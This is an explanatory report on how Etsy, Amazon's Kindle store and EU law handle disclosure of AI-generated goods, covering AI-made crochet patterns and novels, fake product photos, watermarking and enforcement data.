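# Marketplace disclosure rules and consumer fraud law for AI-generated goods

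## What AI-generated goods are and who can be told about them

AI-generated goods are products whose actual text, images, sound or translation came from a generative AI tool. Those sold on online marketplaces include novels, cookbooks, art prints, pet portraits, stock photographs and craft patterns. They are listed alongside human work, and many sellers do not mention how they made them. Since 2022 marketplaces and lawmakers have written rules about disclosure, meaning a seller's statement to the platform, the buyer or both that they used AI. Older consumer law also applies, since it forbids all sellers to mislead buyers. How well a rule works depends largely on the type of sale, as two ordinary purchases show.

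A crochet pattern is a set of written instructions, sold as a PDF, that buyers choose from a picture of the finished item. Bellingcat's *Don’t Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online* (2025), a guide from an investigative journalism group, examines a pattern for a toy Highland cow on Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade goods. The horns, hooves and scarf change from one picture to the next, and the hair does not look like yarn. When customers complained, the seller confirmed that AI had made the images, so nobody had crocheted the cow they showed. In *Fake Crochet Patterns Are Fooling Makers. Here’s How to Spot Them*, the crochet designer Toni Lipsey describes paying for a counterfeit of her own bag pattern. Its instructions did not produce the bag in the listing, and its measurements made no sense to anyone who crochets. Plagiarism Today's *The AI Invasion of Knitting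 and Crochet* (2025) explains that such instructions fail because every step has to fit all the others, and a model writes the steps without making the item to check that they work. Better models may write better patterns, but a seller who doesn't test a pattern by crocheting it still can't know whether it works.

A writer in Cape Town who uses the pseudonym "Coral Hart" produced more than 200 romance novels for Amazon's Kindle store with models such as Claude and Grok. According to Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself*, she sold about 50,000 copies and did not disclose how she made them. A reader who buys one gets a romance, as the cover promised, and may well enjoy it. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* quotes Elizabeth Ann West, whose company publishes only AI-generated novels, as saying, "If you hide that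 there's A.I., it sells just fine."

The crocheter would have the same complaint if a human swindler had drawn the cow. *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy’s handmade promise* (Sataua, 2026) describes a buyer who paid $4.38 for picnic-table plans on Etsy and received instructions for a different table, which were free elsewhere. The listing used a furniture company's photograph without permission. It is unclear whether AI was involved, but the buyer's case for a refund is the same either way. The romance reader did not receive faulty goods, so her only possible complaint is that nobody told her a machine wrote the book.

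Books like Hart's are no longer rare. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran detection software over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon and matched them to sales records. In 20% of the books, the software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI. Those books accounted for 12.1% of sales in their launch period, so they sold worse than average, but the best seller among them sold 80,431 copies. None of the 14,419 books carried any statement about AI. The percentages are based on the software's estimates, and it surely misclassified some books.

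### The product, the listing and the seller

AI can enter a sale at three points, and complaints about "AI slop" tend to run them together.

In Hart's case, AI made the product itself, as it does when it generates a digital print or the instructions in a pattern PDF. An AI-made product can have an honest description. West's company, for example, puts a disclaimer on its Amazon pages.

In other cases the product is real and AI made only the listing, meaning the pictures and text that advertise it. Bellingcat followed a craze for coffee mugs that appeared to be carved from amethyst and rose quartz. Customers received real mugs that looked little like the pictures. Some people who ordered a "stained glass" cat lamp for under $23 received one made of airbrushed plastic. Sellers can also use AI in a listing without deceiving anyone, for instance to tidy the background of a genuine photograph.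 At the extreme, the advertised product does not exist. 404 Media's *Scammers Sell Seeds for Exotic AI-Generated Flowers That Don’t Exist* describes listings for plants that bloom in the shape of birds and cat heads. This scam predates image generators, but they made it easier and more widespread.

The author and reviewers of a product may also be fabricated, though this is hard to prove. Bellingcat looked up "Ethan Neulife", whom Amazon listed as the "experienced author" of a cookbook for a renal diet, and found no trace of him beyond cached copies of the book's own listings. His portrait closely resembled an AI-generated stock image. This suggests he was invented but doesn't prove it, since some real authors guard their privacy. Reviews are even harder to judge. KnitHacker's *Trusting Your Spidey Sense* (2026) describes a pattern shop less than three months old with gushing five-star reviews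 and no photographs of finished projects. Either a chatbot or the seller's friends could have written those reviews.

Buyers also use genuine reviews to warn each other when nobody else has. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% voiced a suspicion that AI had written the book. The figure was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though that is based on only 37 reviews. It was 5.7% for gardening books, where reviewers cited concrete signs such as authors who did not seem to exist. Some reviewers mentioned AI only as an insult for generic writing. A buyer who looks only at the star rating would miss most of these suspicions. The book that drew the most suspicion had 4.1 stars, even though half its critical reviews mentioned AI.

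These distinctions matter because a rule aimed at one point of the sale can miss the others. Requiring a real photograph would have caught the Highland cow, but a novel has no finished object to photograph. A buyer who sees only "made with AI" under a mug can't tell whether the words refer to the mug's design or to the picture of it.

### Four audiences for a disclosure

Suppose Hart had wanted to be open about her methods. She would first have had to decide whom to tell.

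Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require authors who publish through its self-publishing service to "inform us" of AI-generated text, images or translations, but do not commit Amazon to passing that information on. An author can therefore comply fully without any reader learning that AI was used. Outsiders cannot see how many of the writers whose books Chakrabarty and colleagues examined had told Amazon.

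She could tell the buyer, as West does on the product page and as Etsy requires in the listing description. But buyers may still miss the disclosure. Bellingcat warns that some sellers bury it in text or images, counting on buyers not to read closely, and then claim the pictures were only for illustration. Etsy's published rules already required disclosure in June 2025. Yet in October 2026 the company said that many active buyers could not tell which items involved AI, and that this was among the top three barriers to their shopping there more often (Morton, 2026, *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules*).

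Disclosure can also be made to software, without the seller doing anything. The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. In August, Uuk (2026) reported in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text written by Claude. A romance drafted with Claude may therefore come to carry a signal that software can detect but a person reading it on a Kindle would not notice.

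The last audience is regulators. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities enforce the EU rules, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) advises providers that rely on the Act's transition period to document their grounds for doing so. An inspector might one day ask for that document, but a shopper won't.

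Information does not pass from one of these audiences to the next unless someone passes it on. Amazon would have to print the author's answer on the book's page. A store would have to run detection software on each upload and show customers the result. So a rule can ensure that the seller discloses without ensuring that the buyer knows, or the reverse.

### Generated or assisted, label or marking

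Most disclosure rules need a threshold, because many writers and designers now use AI for something. The usual threshold separates AI-generated work, in which the tool made the words, images, sound or translation, from AI-assisted work, in which a person made them and used AI only to edit, check or suggest ideas. Amazon treats text an AI tool wrote as AI-generated even if the author edits it substantially afterwards.

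Amazon distinguishes AI-generated from AI-assisted content by who produced it, regardless of how much effort went into it. If a novelist has a model draft a chapter and then spends a month rewriting it, the chapter is still AI-generated. A book whose whole plot came from a chatbot is AI-assisted if the novelist wrote every sentence herself, and she doesn't have to disclose the AI use to Amazon. Etsy, by contrast, counts an image generated from a seller's own prompt as designed by the seller, provided the seller discloses the AI use.

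The line also depends on how the text was produced, which the finished text may not reveal. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that 17.1% of the novels they studied had some detected AI text, but no more than a quarter. Some of those novelists probably generated a few scenes, while others may have written everything and used a tool to smooth their sentences. Amazon's rule treats the two groups differently, but a detector's percentage cannot show which group an author belongs to.

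A label is a notice about AI use that the buyer can see, such as a line in the description or a badge on the picture. A marking is a machine-readable signal in or attached to the file, such as a watermark hidden in pixels or word choices. The EU rules require labels on deep fakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic, and markings on AI output more broadly. An AI-generated romance novel is not a deep fake, so the labelling duty for deep fakes does not cover it.

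A seller's label depends on the seller's honesty, and leaving it off takes no skill. The AI company's tool adds a marking without needing the seller's cooperation, but shoppers need software to read it. A marking also does not always stay with the goods. For example, data attached to an image file does not carry over to a mug printed with that image.

### Five answers and what divides them

Marketplaces and governments handle the disclosure of AI-generated goods in five broad ways. Etsy requires sellers to disclose AI use to buyers, while Amazon's Kindle store requires authors to disclose it to the store. Some stock image sites, which license pictures to publishers and advertisers, ban AI images or keep them separate from the rest. A fourth approach is to rely on ordinary consumer fraud law, which already covers sellers who mislead buyers about something likely to affect their decision, whatever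 tool the sellers used. The EU and several other jurisdictions require marking or labelling by statute.

Much of the disagreement is about whether buyers care where a product came from, and the evidence so far is mixed. Etsy's customers say that uncertainty about AI puts them off, while Hart's readers bought many of her books. West's remark is consistent with both if people mind once they know. Andrei Hagiu, a business professor at Boston University, told Sataua that a buyer can be perfectly happy with a product without knowing whether it was handmade. If origin makes no difference to buyers, fraud law is enough for the cow, and the novel needs no rule.

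If it does make a difference, labels and markings may still not help. A notice has little effect if few people read it, and if it drives buyers away from an honest seller, competitors who don't disclose benefit.

It therefore matters whether anyone can check a claim about origin. Hagiu expects enforcement to be costly and imperfect. Dibia cites experiments in which people identified AI-written self-descriptions 50 to 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing, although people who use these models daily for writing do much better. Professionals struggle too. In 2026 the publisher Hachette canceled *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, after an outside analysis classified it as largely AI-generated. Hachette had conducted a long review of the text, yet the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) reported in April that there was still no consensus about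 how the book was written. If nobody can check, a disclosure rule mainly affects people who would have been honest anyway.

The rules have come quickly. Cader (2023), in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*, reported Amazon's rules within days, and Modern Retail (2024) covered Etsy's standards the following summer. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* gives the main timetable for the EU AI Act, Addleshaw Goddard (2026) covers the code of practice, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, records the end of the grace period.

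| Date | Turning point |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Getty Images bans AI-generated images |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| September 2023 | Amazon requires Kindle authors to tell it about AI-generated content |
| July 2024 | Etsy's Creativity Standards admit art made from a seller's own AI prompts |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| October 2024 | A US federal rule against fake reviews takes effect |
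| September 2025 | China's AI labelling rules take effect |
| Early 2026 | Hachette cancels *Shy Girl* |
| June 2026 | The European Commission publishes a voluntary code on marking and labelling |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act's transparency duties begin to apply |
| 22 October 2026 | Etsy bans AI-generated patterns and other instructions |
| 2 December 2026 | The AI Act's marking duty extends to systems already on the market before August |

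## Etsy's rule that sellers tell buyers

Etsy allows AI-generated goods if sellers tell buyers that they used AI. The company regards AI as another tool for makers. When Etsy rewrote its rules in July 2024, Josh Silverman, then its chief executive, wrote that "makers almost always use tools to bring their creativity to life," according to MediaPost's *Etsy Hopes 'More Human' Can Fend Off Tech Rivals*.

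James Ossman, Etsy's vice president of customer operations, argued against a blanket ban on AI in an October 2026 announcement, which Rijo (2026) quotes in *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing*. Nearly six million people sell on Etsy, and almost 90% of them run their shops alone. Ossman said a ban would treat sellers who use AI to carry out a creative idea or speed up administrative work the same as those who use it to misrepresent an item or obscure whether any person had much to do with it. He wanted AI to support sellers' craft without replacing it, and buyers to be able to understand what they were buying.

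Kruti Patel Goyal, chief executive since January 2026, compares AI with knitting looms. Morton's *Incoming Etsy CEO Says AI Will Help Sellers* reports that at a question-and-answer session in November 2025, she told sellers about a seller she had talked with years earlier who raised and sheared her own sheep, spun the yarn and knitted it. That seller worried about others using knitting looms, because their goods looked similar to hers and competed with them on price. Etsy welcomed both. Patel Goyal agreed that the two kinds of goods were very different and said it was Etsy's job to show buyers the difference. She said she would handle AI the same way, by showing handcrafted work to people who want it and AI art to people who want that.

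Sellers in the live chat disagreed. "AI is NOT the same as knitting loom!!!" one wrote, to applause. Another said that new shops already struggled because Etsy was so crowded, and that AI products would make this worse. The second complaint is harder for Etsy to answer. A loom makes a knitter faster, but she still needs yarn and time for every scarf, and the scarf exists before anyone buys it. Someone with an image generator can list hundreds of prints in a day before printing any of them. Patel Goyal's argument may still hold at that volume, but only if buyers can tell the two kinds of work apart.

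### The rules before October 2026

Etsy's Creativity Standards of July 2024 replaced an older Handmade Policy and sorted everything on the site into four categories. In Modern Retail's examples, a hand-thrown pot is "made by" the seller, vintage items are "handpicked by" her, and beads or party decorations are "sourced by" her. The fourth category, "designed by," covers original designs that another firm prints or that buyers download. Etsy also puts AI work there, giving as examples a fantasy scene generated from the seller's prompt and a portrait of the buyer's pet. The seller must disclose the use of AI in the listing description. Etsy doesn't allow sellers to sell bundles of AI prompts, even though writing the prompt is what makes the seller the designer of the resulting picture.

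Etsy revised the standards on 10 June 2025. The revised text still places AI work under "designed by" and still requires sellers to disclose it. It also requires items that sellers make with computerized tools, such as 3D printers or laser cutters, to follow the seller's original design. It isn't clear whether a 3D model generated from a seller's prompt would qualify, because the standards list AI creations separately from original designs.

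Etsy's *Seller Policy* (2026), in force since 9 July 2026, repeats the duty in a sentence that already appears in an earlier copy of Etsy's *Our House Rules*. The duty applies only to the item. A potter who photographs a real mug and uses AI to generate the kitchen around it has made the mug herself, so she has nothing to disclose under this clause. A separate clause on pictures requires sellers to use their own photographs or video and rules out stock photos and artistic renderings, with limited exceptions for custom items and for goods that a partner firm produces. On a plain reading, that clause already excluded pictures like the AI-generated Highland cow, but Etsy still wrote a stricter rule three months later.

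Etsy's general penalties apply to sellers who leave out an AI disclosure, because the policy sets no specific one. Etsy may remove a listing that breaks its policies and keep the listing fee. It may also suspend or close the seller's account, and the seller still owes any outstanding fees.

### Unedited photos and a ban on bots

On 22 October 2026, Ossman announced that Etsy would require at least one unaltered photograph of the actual item, reject listings that bots generate without human involvement, and ban AI-generated patterns, recipes and similar guides. Rijo notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not explain transition periods, penalties for individual violations or what would happen to existing listings. Morton reported the same day that Etsy's policy pages already carried the new wording, so a cautious seller would treat the rules as in force.

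Sellers may not crop, straighten, resize or brighten the one photograph that must be unaltered, even if the edit would not materially change how the product looks. They may edit the other pictures, including with AI, if the results match the product. Morton points out that the ban on edits could disrupt sellers who have never used AI, and that Etsy has not explained how it will tell a deliberate edit from automatic processing. The requirement also depends on the type of product, according to Morton and to Radar Digital's *Etsy requires real photos and updates rules for AI in listings* (2026).

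| Product | Picture Etsy requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Most physical items | At least one unedited photograph of the actual item against a real background |
| Custom items made to order | Photographs of items the seller has already made |
| The seller's designs printed on standard goods such as T-shirts and mugs | Demonstration images, if the seller has permission to use them |
| Digital products that buyers look at | A preview of the content on sale |
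| Digital products with nothing to look at | Representative images, including AI-generated ones, that do not mislead |
| Patterns, recipes and seeds | At least one unedited photograph of a result made or grown with the product |

The last row deals with the seeds for flowers shaped like birds, since a seller can't photograph a plant that doesn't exist. The third row leaves a gap, because a seller who puts an AI design on mugs from a printing firm can advertise them with a mock-up, and the buyer may be the first person to see an actual mug.

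The rule against bots covers products as well as listings. Etsy expects sellers to prompt, select and shape each item individually. Morton notes that the company has not specified how much involvement is enough, or whether the rule applies to outside listing tools that connect to Etsy with its support. A seller who types one line per print and accepts the first result might comply. Buyers couldn't tell how involved the seller had been, and Etsy probably couldn't either.

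### Why patterns are the exception

Etsy still allows AI art if sellers disclose it, but it bans AI-generated instructions. The ban covers recipes, instruction manuals, woodworking and construction plans, and patterns for knitting, crochet, sewing, embroidery, quilting and beading. According to Morton, Etsy's reason is that people buy instructions to get a particular result. If a generated pattern has mistakes, the buyer may not find them until she has put hours of work and yarn into it.

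Disclosing that a pattern was made with AI warns a buyer of a risk but doesn't tell her whether the pattern works, and she usually can't read the instructions until she has paid for them. With an AI print, she can see in the listing more or less what she will get and decide whether she likes it.

Crochet buyers had complained for a long time before Etsy acted. Sataua recounts that by 2024 shoppers were reporting that their patterns produced plush toys that looked nothing like the pictures, and they suspected AI. At the November 2025 session, a seller told Patel Goyal that many AI-generated crochet patterns on the site were scams. Ossman acknowledged in October 2026 that Etsy had not always addressed sellers' concerns as directly or quickly as it would have liked.

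The ban is broader than the reason for it, because it covers a designer who generates a draft with AI, crochets it, corrects the stitch counts and sells instructions that work. Ossman confirmed in a video that the instructions themselves must be the seller's own original work. People can also write useless patterns without AI, and Etsy addresses this by requiring a photograph of a real result, whoever wrote the instructions. If every seller obeyed the photograph rule, the ban would add little, because anyone who followed a pattern through to a finished toy would have found the mistakes.

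One plausible reason for having both is that sellers can steal or fake a photograph. The seller of the picnic-table plans used a furniture company's picture, and an image generator can produce a convincing snapshot of a crocheted cow on a sofa. But it is no easier for Etsy to establish who wrote a PDF. The ban is most certain to catch sellers who had been disclosing their AI patterns as Etsy asked, because those who didn't disclose them can continue to say nothing.

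### What a buyer sees

An Etsy seller who discloses the use of AI does so in the listing description, in their own words. The item description also shows which of the four categories the item belongs to, a feature Etsy introduced to give buyers more transparency about why an item belongs on the site, according to its *2024 Transparency Report* (2025). The category doesn't show whether AI was used. An illustrator who paints a fox by hand and sends the file to a printing firm gets "designed by a seller," and so does someone who types "watercolor fox" into an image generator. Buyers therefore depend on the seller to disclose AI in the description.

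Buyers can't easily avoid AI work when they search, either. When asked at the November 2025 session whether Etsy would let buyers filter out AI-generated products, Patel Goyal did not promise a filter. She talked about getting better at showing people what they value, and said, "It's not about what is or isn't on the platform." The three changes of October 2026 did not include a filter. One seller on Reddit wanted "an option to never see AI, period." *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings* (Wahba, 2026) describes how Etsy's search software infers each customer's taste and picks listings to match. A shopper who dislikes AI art therefore depends on the software to detect that preference.

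Another commenter there objected to the idea that buyers who want handmade goods can search for the word, and asked why handmade work wasn't the default. Searching works only if sellers use the word honestly. Which?, a British consumer group, checked furniture that Etsy sellers advertised as handmade and found the same products on mass-market sites. *Etsy sellers duping buyers with 'handmade' items* gives the example of a "handmade" bookshelf at £60 that Which? also found on Amazon for £28.88 and on Alibaba, a Chinese wholesale site, for £10. A chest of drawers cost £175 on Etsy and £72.99 elsewhere. Sellers can mislabel goods this way without AI, and those who do use AI can hide it by leaving the disclosure out of the listing.

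When a seller doesn't disclose AI use, the listing looks the same as one for human work, and Etsy disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of what sellers write. Whether the omission also breaks consumer law is a separate question. On Etsy, an unhappy buyer first writes to the seller. If the seller doesn't resolve the problem within 48 hours, the buyer can ask Etsy to step in. Buyers can open a case if the item never came, came late, came damaged or didn't match its listing. The crochet buyer has a good case that the item didn't match. The fox buyer would have to argue that the undisclosed use of an image generator makes the print different from its description, because Etsy does not list a missing disclosure as a ground for a case.

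The refund system seems to work well for the complaints it covers. About 0.5% of orders led to a case in 2024, and Etsy resolved cases in an hour and a half on average. But a refund helps only the buyer who asked for it. The buyer of the picnic-table plans told Sataua that after the seller returned the $4.38, they tried to report the listing to Etsy but could no longer reach support through the order. The listing was still up in late October 2026, about a year and a half after the purchase. Etsy did not respond to Sataua's request for comment.

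Etsy's Seller Policy also restricts how members may warn one another. A member may not message another to steer them away from a particular shop, discuss a dispute with another member in public areas, or buy something solely to leave a bad review. These rules protect honest shops from sabotage by sellers competing for the same searches. They also make it harder for a crochet designer who recognizes an AI-generated pattern to buy it, test it and tell people.

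That leaves buyers to look for signs themselves. FIT's *Beware of AI-Generated Fake Etsy Products*, from the Fashion Institute of Technology in New York, advises them to be wary of soft focus and vague or missing backgrounds, and to message the seller before buying. It also says that some genuine photographs look like this. Sellers who work by hand can offer better evidence. Silverman told Axios (2024) that he would encourage every seller to post a video of themselves making the item, and that Etsy promotes such videos. A video helps buyers, but a shop may lack one only because the seller dislikes being filmed.

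### The artists' complaint

Disclosure does little for artists who object to competing with AI at all. In 2024 one artist complained to NBC News that AI-made pet portraits were outranking hers in Etsy's search results and selling for a fraction of her price. Etsy lists a portrait of the buyer's pet among its examples of permitted AI work, so her competitors could follow every rule, including disclosure, and still appear above her. The disclosure helps her only if shoppers read it and then decide to pay more for a person's work.

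Besides risking the sale, a seller who discloses that AI made a print tells competitors that they may be free to copy it. Craft Industry Alliance, a trade body, has warned craft sellers that copyright protects only works of human creativity, so they cannot stop others from copying their AI-generated works. One of the Reddit sellers predicted that only scammers looking for art to steal would search for AI on purpose.

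Etsy has a commercial reason to care about this. Its active buyers peaked at around 93 million in 2023 and fell to 86.5 million by the end of 2025, and Wahba attributes part of the decline to AI art and bot-made listings. That is plausible and fits Etsy's finding that confusion about AI is one of the main things keeping buyers away. But resold factory goods were putting people off before generative AI arrived, and nobody has separated the two effects.

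In late October 2026 Etsy reported that active buyers had grown for the first time in two years. *Etsy CEO addresses friction of AI vs. human creativity* (James, 2026) places that growth in the third quarter, which ended three weeks before Ossman announced the new rules, so the rules can't have caused it. On the call about those results, Patel Goyal told analysts that human creativity and craftsmanship would matter more as AI made products easier to copy. If so, Etsy loses money whenever a buyer can't tell human-made goods from AI-generated ones.

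The Straits Times' *Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site’s new AI policy* (2026) reports a separate protest in November 2026, when sellers left over terms that would let Etsy and its partners train AI on their shops' content. Etsy then revised the terms.

### What checking would cost

Hagiu, the Boston University professor who expects enforcement to be costly, told Sataua that "handmade" is hard to define precisely and harder still to verify at scale. One seller makes an item from scratch, another assembles bought components, and a third designs something that a factory produces, but the finished objects may look the same. He finds the aims of Etsy's AI rules understandable but sees a similar problem in them. He would separate permission to sell on Etsy from certification that an item is handmade, so that Etsy would not have to verify every shop.

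Etsy carries more than 100 million items, many of them cheap. Paying an inspector to spend ten minutes on a $4 print would cost Etsy more than it could earn from the print, and the inspector might still not know whether it was made with AI.

Etsy has responded by relying on software and changing what it checks. It already uses automated systems, staff and reports from members to find violations. Ossman promised more removals in the coming months as detection improves, along with an easier way to report misleading AI images. According to Radar Digital, Etsy will at first use these reports to improve its enforcement systems, and a report will not automatically lead to a penalty, so a reported listing may stay up.

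Etsy can't observe how a seller made an item, but it can enforce the photograph rule by checking whether the listing includes a plausible photograph of the item. A missing photograph is easy to spot, and so is one copied from another listing. The rule also shifts work to sellers, who must now make the item before they can photograph it. It will probably do most against careless sellers, such as those whose pictures show the same toy cow with different horns. A determined cheat can generate a good fake, and Etsy must then estimate from the image whether AI made it. The rule doesn't affect the fox print, since a preview of a digital file is the file's own content.

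### Etsy's record on removals

Etsy publishes enforcement figures every year, mostly as changes from the previous year. In 2022 it removed 1.9 million listings for breaking any of its policies, 16% more than in 2021. Etsy's *2023 Transparency Report* records twice as many removals as in 2022, which implies about 3.8 million. Removals then fell 25% in 2024, to about 2.9 million. Etsy attributes the fall mainly to a cleaner marketplace at the start of the year, more precise detection and better guidance for sellers. Outsiders can't check that explanation, because removals would also fall if Etsy searched less thoroughly.

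By contrast, removals for passing off goods that don't belong on Etsy rose. In 2023 Etsy removed four times as many listings under its Handmade Policy as in 2022. In 2024 removals under that policy and the Creativity Standards that replaced it rose another 22%, to nearly five times the 2022 level. Etsy also suspended "1.5x more sellers" on these grounds in 2024 than in 2023. It does not give the absolute numbers behind these ratios.

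Those gains are evidence that Etsy can enforce rules about origin when it invests in doing so, but they are little evidence of how well it enforces its AI disclosure rule. In 2024 Etsy focused its detection on resellers of mass-produced items. A resold lamp is comparatively easy to catch because the same lamp tends to turn up in many shops, while an undisclosed AI print may exist in only one. The 2024 report doesn't separately count AI listings or missing disclosures. Etsy also estimated that in 2023 users came across content that broke the Handmade Policy 60% less often than before. That estimate is unlikely to include AI prints that nobody has detected, and properly disclosed AI prints don't break any rule.

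Etsy's own systems generated 93% of the flags on listings in 2024 and members generated 7%, which may reflect good software or buyers who don't know what to report. About two years after the crochet complaints, Etsy published its report for 2025 on 1 July 2026 and listed the misleading use of AI imagery among the new kinds of abuse it meant to tackle. *Etsy to Work on Letting Sellers Appeal Listing Policy Violations* (Steiner, 2026) quotes the company as adding that detection based on large language models, which it had introduced widely the year before, was already faster and more accurate.

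More automated enforcement also means more mistakes against honest sellers. EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Sellers Feel Caught Between Dropshippers and Enforcers* (2025) describes sellers who felt harmed both by Etsy's takedown bots and by the mass-produced goods that the bots missed. Etsy has since let some sellers appeal the removal of individual listings, starting with removals for violating its Creativity Standards. In Etsy's *New ways to navigate listing removals* (2026), the head of its trust and safety team promises that all sellers will be able to appeal under most policies by the end of 2026. An illustrator whose fox painting is wrongly removed as undisclosed AI can then give the team more context, though she will have to find a way to show that she painted it.

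## Amazon Kindle's rule that authors tell the store

Since September 2023, Amazon has required anyone who publishes through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service for e-books and printed books, to tell the company about AI-generated text, images or translations. Etsy asks its sellers for much the same information, but Amazon does not show authors' answers to shoppers.

Amazon's guidelines require authors to report AI-generated content when they publish a new book or edit and republish an existing one. An author doesn't have to report a novel that went on sale before the rule and hasn't been edited and republished since. The rule applies to images on the cover as well as inside the book. Authors don't have to report AI-assisted content, but they must check that both AI-assisted and AI-generated content infringes no copyright and follows Amazon's other rules.

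### Five books under the rule

| How the author made the book | Amazon's category | Must the author report it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model drafted the text and the author rewrote it | AI-generated text | Yes |
| The author wrote the text and a model polished it | AI-assisted | No |
| The author wrote the text and an image generator made the cover | AI-generated image | Yes |
| The author wrote the novel and a model translated it | AI-generated translation | Yes |
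| A chatbot suggested the plot and the author wrote every sentence | AI-assisted | No |

Amazon treats an AI draft that a person rewrote differently from a person's draft that AI rewrote, even if the two finished novels contain the same proportion of AI-written sentences. The rule is unclear when an author asks a model to improve a clumsy page of her own and almost none of her sentences remain. Amazon lets authors use AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" their own work without reporting it, but it also says that a tool that creates "the actual content" has generated that content. The guidelines don't specify what share of the words must change before editing counts as generating, so the author could reasonably conclude that she doesn't have to report the page.

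The rule is easier to apply to covers, where it probably affects authors who don't think of themselves as AI users. A novelist who wrote her book without AI still has to report an AI-generated cover. If she hires a designer, she needs to ask whether the designer generated it with AI. Using software to clean up a photograph she took herself counts as assistance.

Amazon treats an AI translation as AI-generated even if a bilingual editor corrects it heavily, as it does with heavily edited AI text and images. It also requires authors to credit the translator of a translated book in the contributor field. It reserves "Anonymous" for older translations whose translator is unknown, and it doesn't say what to enter when software did the translation.

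An author who takes only her plot from a chatbot doesn't have to tell Amazon, but the rule is less clear for product descriptions. Amazon says its guidelines cover titles, cover art and product descriptions, so an author should arguably also report a description written by a chatbot, though the guidelines' section on AI doesn't mention descriptions.

### The same rules for every book, or a label for readers

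Rogelberg (2026), in *As thousands of AI slop books flood online marketplaces*, quotes an Amazon spokesperson who says the company prevents, detects and removes content that violates its guidelines, "whether AI-generated or not." The guidelines forbid descriptions that mislead customers about a book's contents, and content that typically disappoints customers. Under this approach, Amazon removes a muddled cookbook and keeps a good novel on sale regardless of whether AI wrote either one.

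There are good arguments for Amazon's approach. Someone who buys a useless diet guide loses the same money whether a model or a freelancer wrote it. Amazon can judge whether a description matches a book without finding out who wrote the book, which it often couldn't prove. Authors may also answer more honestly when their answers stay private, since an author who expects a public label to reduce her sales has a reason to lie. Amazon doesn't make this last argument, and nobody outside the company can test it.

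The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for American writers, spent months in talks with Amazon before the rule appeared. In *Amazon’s New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content*, the Guild calls the rule a welcome first step and explains that it had also asked for a disclosure on every listing for an AI-generated book, which Amazon had not agreed to. The Guild wanted to keep readers from buying AI-generated books unwittingly. It also argued that human writers can't fairly compete with content farms, which produce books on an industrial scale. Amazon said it planned to use authors' disclosures to shape its later policies.

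The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, note that Amazon still doesn't tell consumers what authors disclose to it about AI use. They also quote the Authors Guild's current demand that authors, publishers, platforms and marketplaces label AI-generated works and identify any book in which AI generated a significant portion of the writing.

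Amazon and the Guild disagree about what counts as a loss to the reader. If a woman buys and enjoys one of Coral Hart's romances but would have chosen another book had she known how Hart made it, Amazon's quality rules give her no grounds for complaint. The Guild thinks she has lost something, because she couldn't make an informed choice. The Guild's argument is stronger the more readers like her there are.

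A label would require Amazon to ask authors for more detail than its rule does now. If Amazon published only a yes or no, the novelist with the ten-minute cover would carry the same notice as Hart. The rule already names text, images and translations, and listing them separately would solve most of that problem. It would not distinguish a novel with one generated scene from an entirely generated one, which is presumably why the Guild refers to a significant portion. The Guild's own summary of the 2023 rule got the threshold wrong by describing the duty as covering only "fully" AI-generated work. Amazon also counts machine-made text that an author has since edited substantially.

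When Amazon launched Kindle Translate, its AI translation service for KDP authors, in November 2025, it said that readers would see a label on the translations. An author who translates her novel with a different AI tool must tell Amazon, but Amazon does not promise in its guidelines to label that translation for readers.

### Impostors and mushroom guides

Amazon says it enforces its guidelines with machine learning, other automation and teams of human reviewers. It may ask an author for more information before a book goes on sale, and it investigates books that people report. It tells authors when it removes a title, and they can appeal. Failing to report AI-generated content breaks the guidelines, so Amazon could remove a book for that alone. Neither the guidelines nor the spokesperson's statement includes the number of removals, so they can't be compared with Etsy's patchy yearly figures.

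In one of the Guild's examples, from August 2023, Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, found about half a dozen books on Amazon under her name that she had not written and that she believed a model had. Amazon at first asked whether she had registered her name as a trademark, which she hadn't. It took the books down after she publicised the case. An impostor who lies about the name on the cover is unlikely to answer a question about AI honestly, and a public label would fail for the same reason. It helped that Friedman was a real person who noticed the books and had an audience. "Ethan Neulife," the untraceable author of the renal cookbook, probably did not take a real person's name, so no real author is likely to complain about him.

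Waiting for a complaint is most dangerous when a book gives instructions that can hurt people. Also in August 2023, 404 Media reported that Amazon was selling mushroom-foraging guides that appeared to be AI-generated, and the New York Mycological Society warned that the choice of book could be a matter of life or death. The Guardian then ran samples from four such guides through a detector, which rated all four as AI-written. A professional forager told the newspaper that the samples treated smell and taste as ways to identify a mushroom. A beginner can't tell that this advice is bad, and can be poisoned by tasting the wrong species.

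A publisher could have answered Amazon's question truthfully for every one of those guides and kept selling them without readers seeing the answer. A label would be of some use even to readers who don't care who wrote a guide, because it would give them a reason to check it against another one. Having a mycologist read each guide before it went on sale would protect them better, but Amazon is unlikely to pay for that for a cheap e-book.

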